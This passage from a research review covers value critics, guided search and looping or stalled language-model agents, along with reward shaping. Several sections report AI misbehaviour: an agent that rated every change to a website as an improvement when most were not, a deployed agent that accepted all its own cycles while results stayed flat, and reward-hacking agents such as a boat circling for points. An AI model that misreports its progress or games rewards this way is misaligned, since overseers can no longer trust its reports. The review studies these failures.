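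In experiments with three games, ordinary training kept producing agents that followed the cue unless enough levels separated it from the goal, about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third. Methods based on regret generally needed fewer such levels. When the researchers supplied the exact regret, the most flexible of these methods worked in all three games even if only 0.001% of the original levels separated the cue from the goal.

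Exact regret is rarely available, though. In a game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate regret from the best return so far in each level. Chests were scarce in the levels that mattered, so the agent seldom did well enough by chance for its best return to show how much better it could do. And if no existing level separates the cue from the goal, the adversary can't select one unless it can create levels.

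An agent that keeps learning has the same problem if it never visits the states that would correct it, perhaps because it underrates them. Byrnes is more concerned about an agent that avoids those states on purpose because it doesn't want its desires to change, much as he avoids cigarettes so he won't become addicted. Such an agent would need to understand how its own learning works.

Even repeated visits may not correct an estimate that helps produce its own evidence. In Byrnes's example of a fear of spiders, expecting to be afraid triggers the physical reaction, which then seems to confirm that the fear was justified. He suggests that such a fear may survive thousands of harmless encounters and may require carefully designed exposure therapy to correct.

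## Language models guided by learned step scores

Researchers can also treat a language model as an agent when it writes out a solution to a maths problem. The state is the problem plus everything the model has written so far, and an action adds the next step or, in some methods, the next token (a word or part of a word). The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discount, so the value of a partial solution is the probability that this model will reach a correct final answer from there.

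A critic estimates this probability, while a *process reward model* learns to score single steps, usually by whether they are correct. The two scores can differ because a correct step may not help. For example, multiplying out a bracket can be valid algebra and still bring the model no closer to the answer.

In training, a critic helps assign credit. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.8, it gets a credit of 0.5, and training makes the model more likely to write similar steps. A bad critic makes this learning slower or less effective, but the finished model doesn't use the critic. In search, the scores determine which partial solutions the model continues, so one scoring error can make the search discard the only promising one.

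### Critics in training

Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, tested the critic that PPO normally trains alongside a language model, using DeepSeekMath 7B on competition maths problems. To find the true value of a partial solution, they had the model finish it 256 times and took the share of correct answers. They then sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the best one its highest score. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did little better.

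A standard check had not revealed the problem, because it showed the critic explaining 70 to 90% of the variation in returns, which looks like good training. The critic may have scored this well because much of the variation is between easy and hard problems, which a critic can predict without being able to compare two steps on the same problem. Some of its ranking mistakes probably mattered little, since most steps barely changed the chance of success. But it often gave high scores to partial solutions that almost never succeeded.

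VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. The model finishes each partial solution nine times, and the share of correct answers is the value estimate. This estimate is right on average. Its typical error is about 0.17 when the true value is 0.5 and shrinks to zero as the true value approaches 0 or 1. VinePPO identified the best of the five steps much more reliably than the critic did.

VinePPO's sampling made each round of training up to twice as slow for the 7B model and up to five times as slow for a smaller one. Even so, it matched PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took for the larger model and one third for the smaller. The method requires returning to any earlier state, which is easy with text but usually impossible for a robot.

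### Critics that reason before they score

An ordinary critic scores a partial solution in a single pass through its network. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this may not be enough computation. Results in complexity theory suggest that some value functions need more sequential steps than a fixed-depth network can perform, even if it is very large.

They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, repeating the training ten times at each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones. They then trained *generative critics*, which write out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. These had lower error at every size, and their accuracy improved with size. The table shows how often each kind of critic picked the best of several candidate steps.

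| Candidates | Guessing | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

The generative critic is clearly better, but with eight candidates it is still wrong two times out of three.

Value also depends on which model will finish the solution, because a weak model may be almost certain to fail from a position where a strong one would easily succeed. Shan and colleagues therefore give the critic the model's size and recent success rate as inputs. Even with this information, GPT-5 was a poor critic without special training, with a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for a trained critic with 8 billion parameters.

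Better step scores improved problem-solving only slightly. The model trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% for an ordinary critic and about 50% for two methods that use no critic. Each round of training needed about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO.

### When guided search loses to repeated sampling

The simplest way to use more computation on a problem is to have the model solve it many times from scratch. *Beam search* is meant to use the computation better. At each step, the model writes several candidate continuations, a scorer ranks them, and the search keeps only the top few.

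*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared guided search with repeated sampling, using DeepSeekMath 7B and Mistral 7B. A problem counted as solved if at least one finished solution was correct. Guided search solved more problems when each method produced a single solution. As the number of solutions grew, repeated sampling overtook it, in some tests at 4 solutions and in others by 16.

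The table shows the difference in percentage points between guided search and repeated sampling for DeepSeekMath, with a scorer trained to predict success.

| Problems | 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Level 5, with none in training | +1.2 | −32.8 |

Guided search lost even though it wrote eight candidates for every partial solution it kept, which repeated sampling does not do.

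To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches that kept 8 of 64 candidate partial solutions at each step. They called a candidate valid if the model could reach the right answer from it in at least one of 4 or 16 attempts. In 77 to 89% of the failed searches, the scorer had at some point discarded every valid candidate. In the rest, the model had failed to produce a valid candidate. Repeated sampling avoids the first problem because it never discards partial solutions.

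Choosing candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores, raised by up to 12 percentage points the chance that a valid one survived. A larger scorer or more training data might also help, but the experiments didn't include either. The comparison also assumes that somebody can recognise the correct answer among the 32. That is reasonable for computer-checked proofs, but for many other problems, choosing the final answer needs a scorer too.

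### Choosing the best-scored step

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) analyses how a scorer can lead a search to discard every viable candidate. In the paper's model, a candidate's score is its true value plus a bounded bias and random noise. Candidates are either viable, meaning they can still lead to the right answer, or hopeless. The search keeps only the highest-scoring candidate.

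Their proof starts by picking any cutoff score. If every viable candidate scores below it and at least one hopeless candidate scores above it, the search must choose a hopeless one. Suppose there are v viable candidates, each with probability a of scoring below the cutoff, and n hopeless ones, each with probability r of scoring above it. If the noise is independent, the chance of a wrong choice is at least

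aᵛ [1 − (1 − r)ⁿ].

The bracketed term approaches 1 as n grows, however small r is. The same effect inflates Q-learning's targets when the algorithm takes the highest of several noisy estimates. The search also cannot undo a wrong choice, so it has to choose correctly at every step, and its chance of doing so is the product of the probabilities for each step.

For example, suppose the noise is normally distributed and viable candidates are better than hopeless ones by two standard deviations of the noise. If every step offers the same mix, the results are:

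| Viable candidates | Hopeless candidates | Wrong choice at one step | Still viable after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8% | 44% |
| 1 | 7 | 29% | 3% |
| 1 | 63 | 62% | under 0.01% |
| 8 | 56 | 7% | 50% |

A scorer that ranks 92% of pairs correctly is almost useless for finding one viable candidate among 64 over ten steps.

The last row complicates the argument because going from 8 candidates to 64 makes the search safer if the share of viable ones stays the same. With normal noise, an extremely high score is good evidence that a candidate is viable. But Yu and colleagues found that their scorers improved only slightly with more candidates, and sometimes got worse, even though more of the problems then had a valid candidate to find. So real scoring errors are probably more harmful than normal noise.

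Suppose instead that the scorer rates 1% of hopeless candidates above every viable one. With 7 hopeless candidates, the chance that at least one outscores every viable candidate is about 7%. With 56, it is 43%, even if there are eight viable candidates instead of one. After ten steps, the search would still be viable 49% of the time with 7 hopeless candidates per step, and 0.4% of the time with 56.

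Keeping eight candidates helps because the search fails only if hopeless ones take all eight places. If the blind-spot errors were independent, eight of the 56 hopeless candidates would outrank the viable ones less than once in a million steps. But candidates that share a mistaken idea are likely to be overrated together, so they can fill all eight places.

Joo and Klabjan therefore subtract a penalty for similarity from the total score of the candidates the search keeps. For m candidates, the penalty is proportional to m if they are identical and to √m if they are unrelated, so it is twice as large for four identical candidates as for four unrelated ones. In tests on 500 competition problems with two small models, the penalty raised the accuracy of guided search by 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points and added almost no time.

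*Reasoning basin collapse* is a related problem, in which a search explores many lines of reasoning that all use the same underlying strategy. *Escaping Reasoning Basin Collapse with History-Biased Search* (2026) reports better results when the search penalizes strategies it has already tried. The penalty is weaker for promising strategies so that the search is less likely to abandon a good one too soon.

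### Models that search in their own reasoning

Many recent models search without a separate scorer. They write a long chain of reasoning in which they try an idea, check it and perhaps go back. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, argue that this process is often unsystematic. By their definition, a search is *systematic* if it meets three conditions:

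- it makes only allowed moves;
- it reaches at least one goal;
- every state it visits is necessary, either to reach a goal or to rule out a dead end.

They call any other search wandering. This is much broader than a lack of progress towards the goal, since a model that makes one illegal move and quickly gives a wrong answer also counts. They group the failures into eight types:

| Class | Failures |
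|---|---|
| Invalid exploration | Leaving the allowed states; skipping part of the search; going back to the wrong point |
| Unnecessary exploration | Revisiting a state; repeating a loop indefinitely |
| Evaluation error | Using out-of-date information; miscalculating or misreading; giving an answer that contradicts the reasoning |

In one example, a model had to make 24 from the numbers 12, 13, 2 and 8. One solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). The model went back and forth between two failed ideas 90 times, until it ran out of space.

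Lu and colleagues also show why such failures can go unnoticed on easy problems. Suppose a model makes d two-way choices, and m of the possible end points are solutions. If it explores a needed branch with probability q each time, its chance of finding a solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m.

With q = 0.95 and ten solutions, the model succeeds 99% of the time at depth 20, 57% at depth 50 and 6% at depth 100. A benchmark that stopped at depth 20 would make it look almost perfect. (The formula treats the solutions as independent. Solutions that share early branches are lost together, so the decline could start sooner.)

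The six models tested were DeepSeek-R1, two smaller models distilled from it, QwQ-32B, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3. To test how completely they searched, each model had to write out every distinct ordering of a list that could contain repeated items. All six found a smaller share as the number of orderings grew, and the smaller models declined faster. Output limits may also have contributed to the decline, because three of the models could write at most 32,768 tokens and a list of eight different items has 40,320 orderings.

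The eight failure types come from individual examples, which don't show how common each type is. The study also measured only what the models wrote, so it can't show whether a model repeated itself because it overrated an idea or because it forgot having tried it.

### What newer models do

In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b to push a box along a straight corridor to a goal. The models had to write the whole plan in advance, and their accuracy fell sharply when the plan needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. In longer corridors, they often repeated the same move or thought until they reached the token limit.

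A straight corridor leaves almost nothing to search, yet Monti and colleagues interpret these loops as wandering. They attribute most of the errors to miscounting, which also compounds with length. If a model has a 1% chance of losing count at each cell, it gets a corridor of 25 cells right 78% of the time and one of 100 cells right 37% of the time. GPT-5-mini still made such errors when it could use a planning program, because it described the corridor to the program incorrectly.

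Mazes require search, and newer models can do it. In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested models released up to April 2026 on pictures of mazes, without tools. GPT-5.5 found a shortest path, or recognised that there was none, in 96 of 100 mazes. Models typically converted the picture into a text grid and worked through the possible paths step by step, much like breadth-first search. On harder 20-by-20 mazes, GPT-5.5 ran into token limits and solved only 4 of 10. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 31% of the mazes from pictures but 90% when given the correct grid, so most of its failures came from misreading the picture rather than poor search.

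Smaller models also show some order in how they search. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, gave six open-weight models puzzles with several correct answers. The models tended to repeat the same answer, often the one a depth-first search would find first if it began with the most constrained item. On new puzzles where this rule and simple name order predicted different answers, all six models' answers matched the rule more often, by 26 to 45 percentage points. Part of each model's behaviour still looked like random choice among the solutions, and the match doesn't show how the models compute their answers.

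A systematic search must also keep track of the states it has visited. *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studies models trained to write out breadth-first or depth-first searches. In about 68% of the searches that went wrong, the first error was to treat a new state as one already seen, or the reverse. First errors of any kind occurred in only about 0.28% of the decisions about whether a state was new, but at that rate a search with 250 such decisions has about an even chance of going wrong.

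A model can even reach a solution and fail to stop. *ARBOR* (2026) tracks the reasoning of Qwen3-8B on logic puzzles, the 24 game and planning problems. In 15 to 31% of the failed attempts, depending on the task, the model had written a complete, correct solution at some point. In many of these attempts, it then rechecked things it had already verified. Across all attempts, these repeated checks left the model's verdict unchanged at least 95% of the time.

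## Language-model agents that loop or stall

A language model working as an agent takes actions such as running searches, editing files, clicking buttons or walking through a simulated building. The result of each action is added to the agent's history, so the agent should be able to see what has already failed. Yet agents often repeat actions whose results they already have.

### Repeated calls

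*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) defines a *loop* as a repeat of an earlier tool call with the same arguments and the same result. Checking a download twice is not a loop if the second check shows that more of the file has arrived. In one of the paper's examples, the open-weight model Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server but didn't mark the one it found as visited, so its next two searches returned the same server.

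The *loop rate* is the share of tasks with at least one loop. On CodeGym, a set of tasks that need many tool calls, Qwen3-8B had a loop rate of 29.0% when given its full history. Agents on long tasks often have to compress their history, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When Qwen3-8B summarized its history each time it exceeded 4,096 tokens, the loop rate rose to 57.3%.

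In one comparison, all six models failed more often in runs with loops. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% of runs with loops and 12% of runs without them. This doesn't prove that loops cause failure, because hard tasks may cause both, and a failing run often lasts longer, which gives the agent more chances to repeat itself.

Chen and colleagues used the loops as training data. They paired each repeated call with the first later action in the same run that was different and not itself a repeat. They then trained the model to prefer the later action at the point where it had repeated itself. This needs no information about whether the agent solved the task. (If an agent never got out of a loop, the run provided no pair for it.)

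After training on 8,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B looped in only 6.1% of tasks and took 4.7 steps per task instead of 15. But its success rate rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%, so looping probably didn't cause most of its failures. The larger Qwen3-32B's success rate rose more, from 37.7% to 44.8%, and its loop rate fell from 38.5% to 12.9%. In ScienceWorld, a simulated science lab, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on more varied pairs looped less but solved 1.5% of tasks instead of 3.5%.

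### Brief help from a larger model

Jev is a *decision model*, which scores the available actions and picks one without writing out any reasoning. In *Stop Going in Circles* (November 2026), Yu, Ma and colleagues tested it on text-based tasks with a limit of 100 actions. They counted a repetition when Jev took the same action at least three times in the same observed state. Jev repeated itself on 64 of 100 map-reading tasks and solved only 3 of those 64, but it solved all 36 tasks on which it did not repeat itself.

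To remedy this, they let Jev act until it is about to take the same action for the third time in the same state. A larger language model then takes over for at most two actions before handing back control. In one household task, Jev had to put a cooled tomato in a microwave. It put the tomato in uncooled, then kept examining, opening and closing the microwave. The larger model opened the door and took the tomato out, and Jev finished the task six actions later, whereas without help it ran out of actions.

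The table shows success rates, averaged over seven larger models in the last two rows.

| Method | Household tasks | Map reading | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev alone | 77.6% | 39.0% | 54.0% |
| Jev, with repeats replaced by its next choice | 88.8% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Jev, with brief help | 98.6% | 99.1% | 84.1% |
| Larger model throughout | 98.8% | 99.7% | 94.3% |

Replacing repeated actions with Jev's next choice cut repeats in map reading from 5,462 to 42. Brief help left more repeats, 282 in one test, but the agent solved far more tasks. Switching to a different action was often not enough, because Jev needed a better one.

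The timing of the help also mattered. Success in map reading was 99% when repetition triggered the larger model's help, but 74% when the larger model stepped in at random moments for about the same number of actions. Each intervention was short, but together they made up about a fifth of all actions in that test.

A warning based on repetition comes too late if the agent has already made a mistake it can't undo. GPT-6 Astra solved all 100 cooking games when it chose every action, but only 83 when it helped Jev. In the other 17, Jev took an irreversible action that lost the game.

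### Staying in one place

Exact repeats are harder to detect in a three-dimensional world, where a slight rotation changes everything the agent sees. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore recorded the agent's position in *Mine Odyssey*, a benchmark of 180 tasks set in Minecraft replicas of real places. In each task, the agent must visit several locations in order. The researchers counted a *local stay* when an agent spent at least ten consecutive turns within one block of a fixed point.

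GPT-6 Astra spent 2.7% of its turns in local stays and completed 85.6% of the tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash spent 51.7% of its turns in local stays and completed 26.7% of the tasks. It often inspected the map, opened menus and processed screenshots without moving on.

Local stays are a rough measure of wandering, because an agent can learn something useful while standing still. Every other model had less than half of Gemini's share of local stays, yet DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.3-Flash completed fewer tasks than Gemini.

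The measure also misses agents that walk in circles. In the replica of the White House, DeepSeek found a passage blocked and revisited nearby rooms for 143 minutes, until it reached its step limit. Astra entered through the same doorway, found a hallway around the wall and reached the target room in 2.4 minutes. Distance travelled is also a poor sign of progress. Claude Opus 5 walked more than twice as far per task at its lowest reasoning setting as at its highest, but completed 35% of tasks at the lowest setting and 51% at the highest.

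### Visible progress that loses the puzzle

An agent can also make a puzzle impossible to solve while it appears to be making progress. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six puzzle games in September. In one of them, Bolt Unscrew, the player removes boards by moving their screws into free holes. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up a hole, and when no free holes remain, the level is unsolvable, but the player isn't notified.

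On one hard level, an agent removed four boards in three moves and had two free holes left, as in a verified solution. The solution's next move released three more boards and reopened a hole. The agent instead filled the remaining holes and got stuck with 20 of the 24 boards still attached. It took the same path in 10 of 12 retries.

When agents had one free hole left in these retries, about three quarters of their moves filled it and ended the level. Before 28 of the 55 fatal moves, the agent wrote that the move would release a board, which means many of the moves were errors of judgement rather than stray clicks. The agents chose moves much like a planner whose heuristic counts the boards removed and ignores dead ends.

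Dead ends are common in this game. A human player reached one in 52 of 69 attempts, compared with 173 of 439 for the agents. But the human changed approach afterwards and eventually solved every level.

Maze Paint has no dead ends, but some necessary moves show no progress. The player slides through a maze to paint every cell, and can reach the last cells only by crossing painted ones. In the last fifth of the board, 30% of moves in unsuccessful attempts returned to an exact earlier state, compared with 6% in successful ones. (The unsuccessful attempts may have been on harder levels.)

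Zhang and colleagues also placed GPT-5.6-Sol on 24 Bolt Unscrew boards that were already unsolvable. The model recovered, for example by restarting, in only 8 runs. In two thirds of the runs, it attributed the rejected moves to errors such as missed clicks. When the researchers told it that the board required recovery, it recovered in 23 runs. But of 45 runs that recovered after such a hint, 34 reached another dead end, and none solved the level.

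### Noticing a loop without leaving it

In WikiRace, a player tries to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links. Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues (2026) gave language models up to 30 steps in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* and counted a loop whenever a model visited a page more than once. This definition is broader than Chen and colleagues' because it includes returning to a page to try a different link.

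On easy games, where the shortest route is three or four links, Gemini 3 looped in 13% of games and won 62% of those. On hard games, where the shortest route is seven or eight links, it looped in 86% and won 10% of those. It won every hard game in which it didn't loop. Claude Opus 4.5 looped in 92% of hard games. Ziomek and colleagues give its success rate after looping as 1% in one place and 12% in another, but only 12% is consistent with its overall success rate of 18%.

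The models had a list of every page they had visited. In nearly all the loops that Ziomek and colleagues inspected, the model wrote that it had returned to an earlier page but often kept alternating between neighbouring pages.

In one game, Gemini 3 had to find Rojhuwas, a village in India. It went from the page for Rewari, the surrounding district, to the page for Bawal, the subdistrict, because that page should list the villages. Finding no link to Rojhuwas there, it returned to Rewari for much the same reason. It spent most of steps 8 to 30 going back and forth. Both pages were close to the target in subject, but that didn't help it find a route through the links. Although Gemini could read where it had been, its problem was similar to that of the robot pacing around a false peak in the corridor.

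### Agents that judge their own progress

Some agents also decide whether their own work counts as progress. In July 2026, Park and Choi tested an agent that edited a website to attract more sign-ups (*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*). A simulator calculated sign-ups from features such as page size and the number of steps, but the agent couldn't see how.

Park and Choi compared three evaluators, with three runs each. In each of six rounds, the agent proposed a change, and an evaluator decided whether to keep it. The first evaluator relied on the agent's own report. The second was a stronger language model that read the files and the changes but couldn't see the simulated sign-ups. The third kept a change only if those sign-ups rose.

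The website started with an average of about 33 sign-ups. In all 54 rounds, the agent said its change was an improvement, but 56% of the changes failed to increase sign-ups.

| Evaluator | Accepted unhelpful changes | Accepted improvements | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger model | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

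(The last row has no acceptance errors by definition.)

In one run that relied on the agent's report, sign-ups rose from 33 to 104 in three rounds as the agent simplified the process and rewrote the page. Sign-ups fell to 91 after it added customer endorsements and another form field, but the agent recorded six improvements in its log.

The stronger model's errors came mainly from missing information. In a second task, success meant meeting a written checklist, with requirements such as an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The stronger model accepted no unhelpful changes on this task, while half of the changes accepted on the agent's own report were still unhelpful.

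The experiment was small and used one agent model, and the size of the effect depends on how the simulator was built. An outside measure can also be a poor guide. For example, the simulator rewarded removing email verification, which could just produce more fake accounts.

Park and Choi describe a real deployment that prompted the experiment. An agent ran a consumer web service for about six weeks, completing 61 cycles. It evaluated 57 of them and accepted every one. Over the same period, visits, sign-ups, payments and search listings stayed at zero or flat.

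The agent detected that nothing was improving, but its criterion for success was producing a new analysis, and an analysis of the stagnation met this criterion. After a separate evaluator began checking outside results, the agent shifted from writing analyses to releasing changes in its next cycles. This is a single case with no comparison group, and the problem lies partly in the criterion, which the agent satisfied.

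### Why agents get stuck

Most of these agents have no value estimate that researchers can read directly. Jev scores its options, but a high score does not necessarily mean it is likely to complete the task. Researchers therefore have to change an agent's circumstances and infer from its behavior why it is stuck.

The simplest explanation is that the agent has lost its record of what it tried. Chen and colleagues tested this at 300 points in CodeGym runs, after the agent had compressed its history. They either kept or removed the record of its latest call and the result, then sampled its next action eight times. Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 3.3% of samples with the record and 48.8% without it. Memory also affects long tasks more generally. *AgentSpec* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing only the memory component of a GPT-5 mini agent in a simulated delivery job raised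 its average hourly profit from 8.54 to 30.67.

But agents also loop when the record is available. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of CodeGym tasks with its full history. The WikiRace models could read the list of visited pages, and Jev also had its full history. In Bolt Unscrew, Zhang and colleagues had agents retry failed levels with no record of the failed attempt, the full record, or a summary the agents had written. None of the 126 retries succeeded. All 24 summaries the researchers examined attributed the failure to execution or missing information, and none mentioned that the free holes had run out.

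These cases fit better with an implicit misjudgement of which actions are promising. Better knowledge of the rules didn't correct this misjudgement either. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Sol a card explaining each game, the share of rules it stated correctly rose from 43% to 88%, but the share of levels it completed rose only from 50% to 60%. The model could describe a single move but couldn't judge where a series of moves would lead.

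Lost memory and misjudgement can also combine to keep an agent stuck. LRTA* gets out of a loop by revising its estimates, but a language-model agent whose weights don't change has to rely on its record of failed attempts. It can stay stuck if that record is missing, or if reading it doesn't make another action look better.

Training may also give agents no reason to report that they are stuck. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for completing a task and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for extra steps. If it has a probability p of succeeding by continuing, its expected reward is p for continuing and 0 for stopping, so it should continue even if p is one in a million. If an accurate report of being stuck earned 0.1, stopping to report would be better whenever p was below 0.1. A larger reward for such reports would lead the agent to give up on more tasks that it could have solved.

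The evidence for this explanation is weak so far. WikiRace models had to choose a link at every step, so their persistence is little evidence that they would have continued if allowed to stop. Agents in LongPuzzleBench could quit. With only mouse and keyboard actions, GPT-6-Luna abandoned 69% of its sessions, while GPT-6-Astra abandoned none. The agents in Park and Choi's experiment may have claimed improvement because their training favoured positive reports, but they would have made the same claims if they had sincerely misjudged their changes.

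Researchers could distinguish lost memory from misjudgement by pausing an agent just before it repeats itself and running it many times from that point. If restoring the full record stops the repetition, lost memory was probably responsible. If the agent still repeats itself, they could try each available action and let the agent finish the task many times after each one, much as VinePPO does with partial solutions. If the agent consistently prefers actions that rarely lead to success, that would be evidence of misjudgement.

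To test the effect of training, researchers would need to give the model a way to report that it is stuck. They could train two copies, reward only one for accurate reports, and compare them on solvable and unsolvable tasks. If the rewarded copy stopped more often on both kinds of task, it might just have learned to give up. If it stopped more often only on the unsolvable tasks, it might have become better at recognizing dead ends or only more willing to report them. To find out which, researchers could ask both copies to estimate their chance of success before giving either the option to stop.

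## Guidance that pays the agent for not arriving

Most of the looping agents discussed so far earned no reward for looping, but others loop because it earns them more reward than reaching the goal. More accurate value estimates only make these agents loop more reliably.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. To speed up learning, they used *reward shaping*, which adds extra rewards along the way. In their first experiments, the agent earned a reward for driving towards the goal and lost nothing for driving away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their description of the result: the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Part of every lap led towards the goal and earned a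 reward, and the rest cost nothing. (Bellemare and colleagues' bicycle circled too, but its problem was in the learned values, and a change to the update was enough to fix it.)

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat racing game. Players score points by hitting targets along the route, not by making progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, their agent found a lagoon with three targets and circled there, timing its turns to hit them whenever they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored 20% more than human players on average. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy from finishing the race to circling. If each target had given points only once, the agent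 would soon have had no reason to stay in the lagoon.

### Points for every step forward

The corridor shows how large the incentive can be. Suppose the agent earns 1 point for each step towards the goal, nothing for steps away and another 10 points on arrival, with γ = 0.99. Walking straight to the goal from cell 10 earns

(1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹) + 10 × 0.99⁹ ≈ 9.6 + 9.1 = 18.7.

Stepping forward and back forever earns a point on every other move:

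1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50.3.

The best policy is to walk to cell 1 and then move back and forth between cells 1 and 2, which earns about 54.1. An agent with perfect value estimates would therefore come within one step of the goal and never enter it.

The designer could raise the reward for arriving, but it would have to go from 10 points to about 49. Lowering the discount factor γ below about 0.956 would also work, though it would make values smaller far from the goal. With no discount, no finite reward for arriving is large enough, because the points from pacing add up without limit.

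### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that removes this incentive. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a path through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

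The potentials between the first and last states cancel out, so the discounted extra reward over n steps adds up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If the path ends at the goal and the goal's potential is 0, the total is −Φ(s₀). The total is the same if the path never ends, because γⁿ shrinks to zero, as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Every path from a given start therefore earns the same extra reward, so the agent can't gain any by looping.

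In the corridor, let Φ be minus the distance to the goal. A step from cell 10 to cell 9 now earns −0.99 × 9 + 10 = 1.09, and the step back earns −0.99 × 10 + 9 = −0.9. The extra rewards from cell 10 always total 10, so only an agent that reaches the goal earns more.

| Policy from cell 10 | 1 point per step forward | Potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to the goal | 18.7 | 19.1 |
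| Pace between cells 10 and 9 forever | 50.3 | 10 |

The same result holds when moves have uncertain outcomes. Klassen's proof subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation for the optimal values and shows that the shaped values are

Q′(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s).

The values of all actions in a state drop by the same amount, so neither their order nor the action gap changes. The same is true of any other policy's values, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other form of shaping, apart from rescaling the original reward, can make a suboptimal policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

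Without a discount, the guarantee requires that every policy eventually reach the end state and that the end state's potential be 0. The corridor fails the first condition because an agent can pace forever. Suppose the potential is 100 in cells 5 and 6 and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 1, an agent that walks to cell 6 and paces between the two cells gains 100 and keeps it, while one that walks on to the goal loses the 100 and earns only 10. A time limit can cause a similar problem even with a discount, because an agent that runs out of time keeps γⁿΦ(sₙ). Designers can avoid this by treating the potential as 0 wherever an episode ends.

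### What the theorem doesn't promise

The theorem concerns which policy is best, not how soon the agent will find it. The ideal potential is V*. All the shaped values under the best policy are then 0, and in a deterministic world every inferior action has a negative immediate reward, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. But a designer who knew V* wouldn't need to train the agent, so in practice designers use rough approximations. In a grid world where each move earned a reward of −1 and went in the intended direction about 80% of the time, the potential was minus the number of steps to the goal, divided by 0.8.

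A bad potential leaves the best policy unchanged too, but it can slow learning. In tabular Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as initializing the value estimate of every action in state s to Φ(s). If the potential ignores a wall between the agent and the goal, the initial estimates have a false peak at the wall, which the agent has to unlearn.

It can also be hard to express advice as a potential. One method accepts any advice, such as "go right or down", and learns a matching potential while the agent trains. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method could change the best policy even if the potential started at zero, contrary to its inventors' claim, and that bad advice could make the agent settle on a suboptimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues' correction restored the guarantee,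 but good advice then no longer sped up learning. Their alternative biases the agent's choices towards the advice at first and gradually reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, this sped up learning with good advice and still led to the best policy with bad advice.

### The noisy television

When a designer has no advice to give, a novelty bonus can encourage exploration. One common version, like the bonus in Reactive Exploration, rewards the agent for errors in a model's predictions. In a corridor with plain walls, the model soon predicts every cell well, the bonus fades and the agent moves on. But if a television is showing random static, the model can never predict the next picture, so the agent keeps earning the bonus and stays in front of the screen. Researchers call this the *noisy-TV problem*.

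*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested several bonuses in a 30 × 30 grid. Each cell in the left half always showed the same picture of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the right half showed a new random picture on every visit. The agents had no task except to explore, and the paper measured how well each agent's model predicted the left half after 35,000 steps.

| Bonus | Average prediction error in the left half |
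|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Error minus true noise | 1.74 |

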